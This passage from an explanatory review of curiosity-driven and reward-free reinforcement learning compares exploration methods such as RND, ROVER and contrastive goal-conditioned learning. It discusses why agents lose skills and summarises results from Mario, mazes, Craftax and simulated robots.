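| Move | Random features | Inverse-dynamics features |
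|---|---|---|
| Level 1-1 to 1-2 | Strong transfer | Strong transfer |
| Level 1-1 to 1-3 | No transfer | Some transfer |

The researchers attribute the weaker results on level 1-3 to a change in color scheme from day to night. Inverse-dynamics features reflect what the agent's actions do, and a jump looks much the same against any background. A fixed random network is not trained, so a new background could change all its features at once. The forward model would then make large errors everywhere on the new level, and the agent would have little reason to prefer one place to another. This explanation is a guess, and Burda and colleagues say the comparison needs more analysis across many more levels.

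The levels' colors are also in some doubt. The 2017 Mario experiments, which moved a curiosity-only agent between the same levels, treated the second level as dark and the third as bright. If that is right, the change of color can't explain the weaker transfer to the third level.

The 2017 agent also lost a skill, but for a different reason than the robot arm, which stopped lifting in favor of something more interesting. With no further training, the policy the agent had learned on the first level covered an average distance of 319 on the third. After more training there on curiosity alone, the average fell to 98. The agent kept reaching a part of the level it couldn't pass, and it could already predict everything before that point. This left it almost no reward to learn from, and its policy slowly got worse.

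### What lasts after training without rewards

Many researchers now use curiosity for reward-free pretraining, in which an agent explores first and receives a task later. Work from 2026 suggests that agents often retain what they learn about their environment after their behaviors fade.

*Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (Pratticò, Novelli et al., 2026) distinguishes between the places an agent discovers during training and the places its final policy still visits. In one test, the agent started in a middle room with narrow corridors to the rooms around it. Agents trained with RND and several other methods reached different areas during training, but at any moment their policies often stayed mostly in one area. The researchers attribute this to the shifting reward. The agent leaves a room once it is familiar, and the network's predictions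 about that room can then get worse, which raises the reward for going back. The humanoid's return to balancing after 70,000 episodes may be an example of the same cycle.

They also tested a ball in a small U-shaped maze. After 250,000 steps of training, they ran each final policy 50 times and measured the share of the maze that the ball visited in at least one of those runs. The figures are averages over nine training runs.

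| Method | Learning from position and speed | Learning from images |
|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 76% | 76% |
| RND | 48% | 24% |
| ROVER | 83% | 81% |

The trained RND agents covered much less of the maze than a ball moving at random. They may still have explored well during training, since the test used only the final policy. Training was also very short. Its 250,000 steps would be about 15 rounds at the batch size Burda and colleagues used in 2018.

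In its simplest form, ROVER, the researchers' own method, squares the share of time the agent spends in each place and minimizes the sum of these squares. With four rooms, the sum is 1 if the agent stays in one room and 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 if it divides its time equally among them. This target stays the same as rooms become familiar, so the agent still has a reason to return to them.

A stable target did not prevent forgetting by itself. When the researchers deliberately let an early version of ROVER learn from only its latest batch of play, it lost track of rooms it had already explored and went back and forth between them. They fixed this by adding an imaginary state to represent everything the model had no data about, and by penalizing that state. Forgetting can therefore come from a short memory as well as from a reward that fades. The researchers deliberately kept their environments small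 and simple, so the results don't show how well ROVER would work in a game like Mario.

Constant change in behavior may be hard to avoid with a curiosity reward. In *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026) reward an agent for actions whose later consequences are hard to predict. Their agents learn complex behavior in mazes and in Craftax Classic without extrinsic reward. In a simplified mathematical analysis of the method, they found no stable resting point that an agent could easily reach in a nontrivial environment. The mix of situations the agent visits therefore keeps changing throughout training, which is useful for exploring but not for keeping a skill.

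Keller and colleagues got around the problem by training a new policy for the task and reusing only the world model and recorded experience from their 5 million steps of exploration in Craftax Classic. The new policy first practiced briefly inside the world model, then played the real game for 500,000 steps with the task reward. The best score, 15.8, came with the curiosity reward from *Never Give Up*. An agent trained from scratch for 500,000 steps scored 5.9 and needed about 3.1 million steps to reach 15.8.

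The pretrained agent had used 5.5 million steps, including exploration, so the method saves experience only if several tasks share the same world model or if play without a reward is much easier to collect. More practice inside the model also made the new policy adapt less well to the real game, although it helped in a simulated walking task. Keller and colleagues suspect that the model was accurate about familiar situations but poor at predicting the steps needed to get further, so the policy became committed to what the model had already learned.

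These methods also depend on exploring separately from working on a task. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points out that in one earlier method of this kind, the task's reward arrives only after a separate exploration phase. An agent that had to explore and work on the task at the same time would have no obvious moment to stop exploring and save what it had learned.

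### Robots that follow commands

Such behavior can also arise without curiosity. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2025) measured how much curiosity adds when a robot also has a task. The simulated robot had wheels, an arm, a camera and touch sensors. It received commands made of a verb, a color and an object, such as "push red cube", and a reward for carrying them out. Of the 180 possible commands, the researchers used 60 to train ten robots and the other 120 to test them.

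The curiosity reward measured how much each new observation changed the robot's internal estimate of its situation. One group of robots received no such reward, a second received it for sight, touch and arm position, and a third also received it for a voice that named what the robot had just done. More curiosity led to faster learning. After 60,000 training episodes, the third group carried out 85% of the commands they had not been trained on, compared with 41% for the robots without curiosity. But after 120,000 episodes, the robots without curiosity reached 81%.

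Curiosity roughly halved the training the robots needed, but Tinker and colleagues conclude that it is "not strictly necessary" for this kind of learning. Their conclusion applies to robots that have a task reward. Even the robots without curiosity earned a reward for varying their movements, so they still had some incentive to explore. The experiment can't show what the robots would have learned from curiosity alone.

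In another of their experiments, a skill faded even though its reward stayed the same. The researchers swapped the meanings of two commands, so that each called for the action the other described. Nine of the ten robots learned these exceptions to some extent, got worse at them, and later improved again. They apparently lost the exceptions while learning the general meaning of the words, rather than through boredom, as a curious agent might.

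### Skills on the way to a single goal

Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, removed the curiosity reward as well as the task reward. They gave a simulated robot arm one observation of the result they wanted, such as a block in the left-hand bin, and set that result as its goal in every attempt. The arm received no reward even when it succeeded.

The arm learned through contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar representations to things that belong together and different ones to things that don't. Here, an action belonged with the situations that followed it in the same attempt. The policy then chose actions whose representations were most similar to the goal's. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this sounds like a poor way to explore, because an arm that has never reached the goal has no data on what leads there.

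Yet the arm learned to move its hand, then to push the object, and then to pick it up, all before its first success. It also did things with no obvious connection to the goal, such as flipping a lid over or pushing the block far away. On average, it first put a lid on a box after about 3,200 attempts, a block in the bin after 9,300 and a peg in a hole after 15,900. A policy that acted at random never succeeded at any of these tasks in 600,000 attempts. The sequence resembles the early part of the JACO arm's timeline, but once this arm could reach the goal reliably, it explored less and kept doing what worked.

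A later study explains much of this. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, show that the method contains a hidden reward. If ψ(s) is the network's representation of a situation s, and g is the goal, that reward is

ψ(s) · ψ(g).

All representations have length 1, so the product is 1 when the situation looks identical to the goal and 0 when they have nothing in common. The researchers prove that the policy maximizes the discounted sum of this product, under an assumption about how well the training works.

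At the start, almost every situation has a representation similar to the goal's, so the agent will go anywhere. Contrastive learning then teaches the agent to tell apart the situations it has visited. Training removes what their representations all share with the goal's, because it doesn't help distinguish them, and their similarity to the goal falls toward zero. The agent moves on to places whose representations are still similar to the goal's. When it reaches the goal, the representations of situations along the successful path become more similar to the goal's, and the agent follows that path again.

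The researchers tested this by altering the network's representations. When they gave a patch of a four-room maze a representation like the goal's, the agent often detoured through it, even on attempts that reached the real goal. When they gave one room the opposite of the goal's representation, the agent avoided it. They also reproduced the exploration in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle using a table of representations instead of a neural network. When the table instead stored a separate similarity value for every pair of situations, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience, so the compact representations matter more than the network.

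These results show that an agent can learn a series of skills without a separate curiosity reward. Something like curiosity may still play a role, because the hidden reward also decreases in places the agent has already visited. The important difference from curiosity alone is that the agent has a goal to find, and the path to it becomes more rewarding with repetition instead of less. All the tests involved reaching a goal, so it's unclear how far the explanation applies to other tasks.

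Bastankhah and colleagues also gave an agent a goal that didn't exist anywhere in the maze, and it still explored all four rooms. The rooms lost their similarity to the goal roughly in the order the agent visited them, and no path became more attractive, much as one would expect of a curiosity-only agent.
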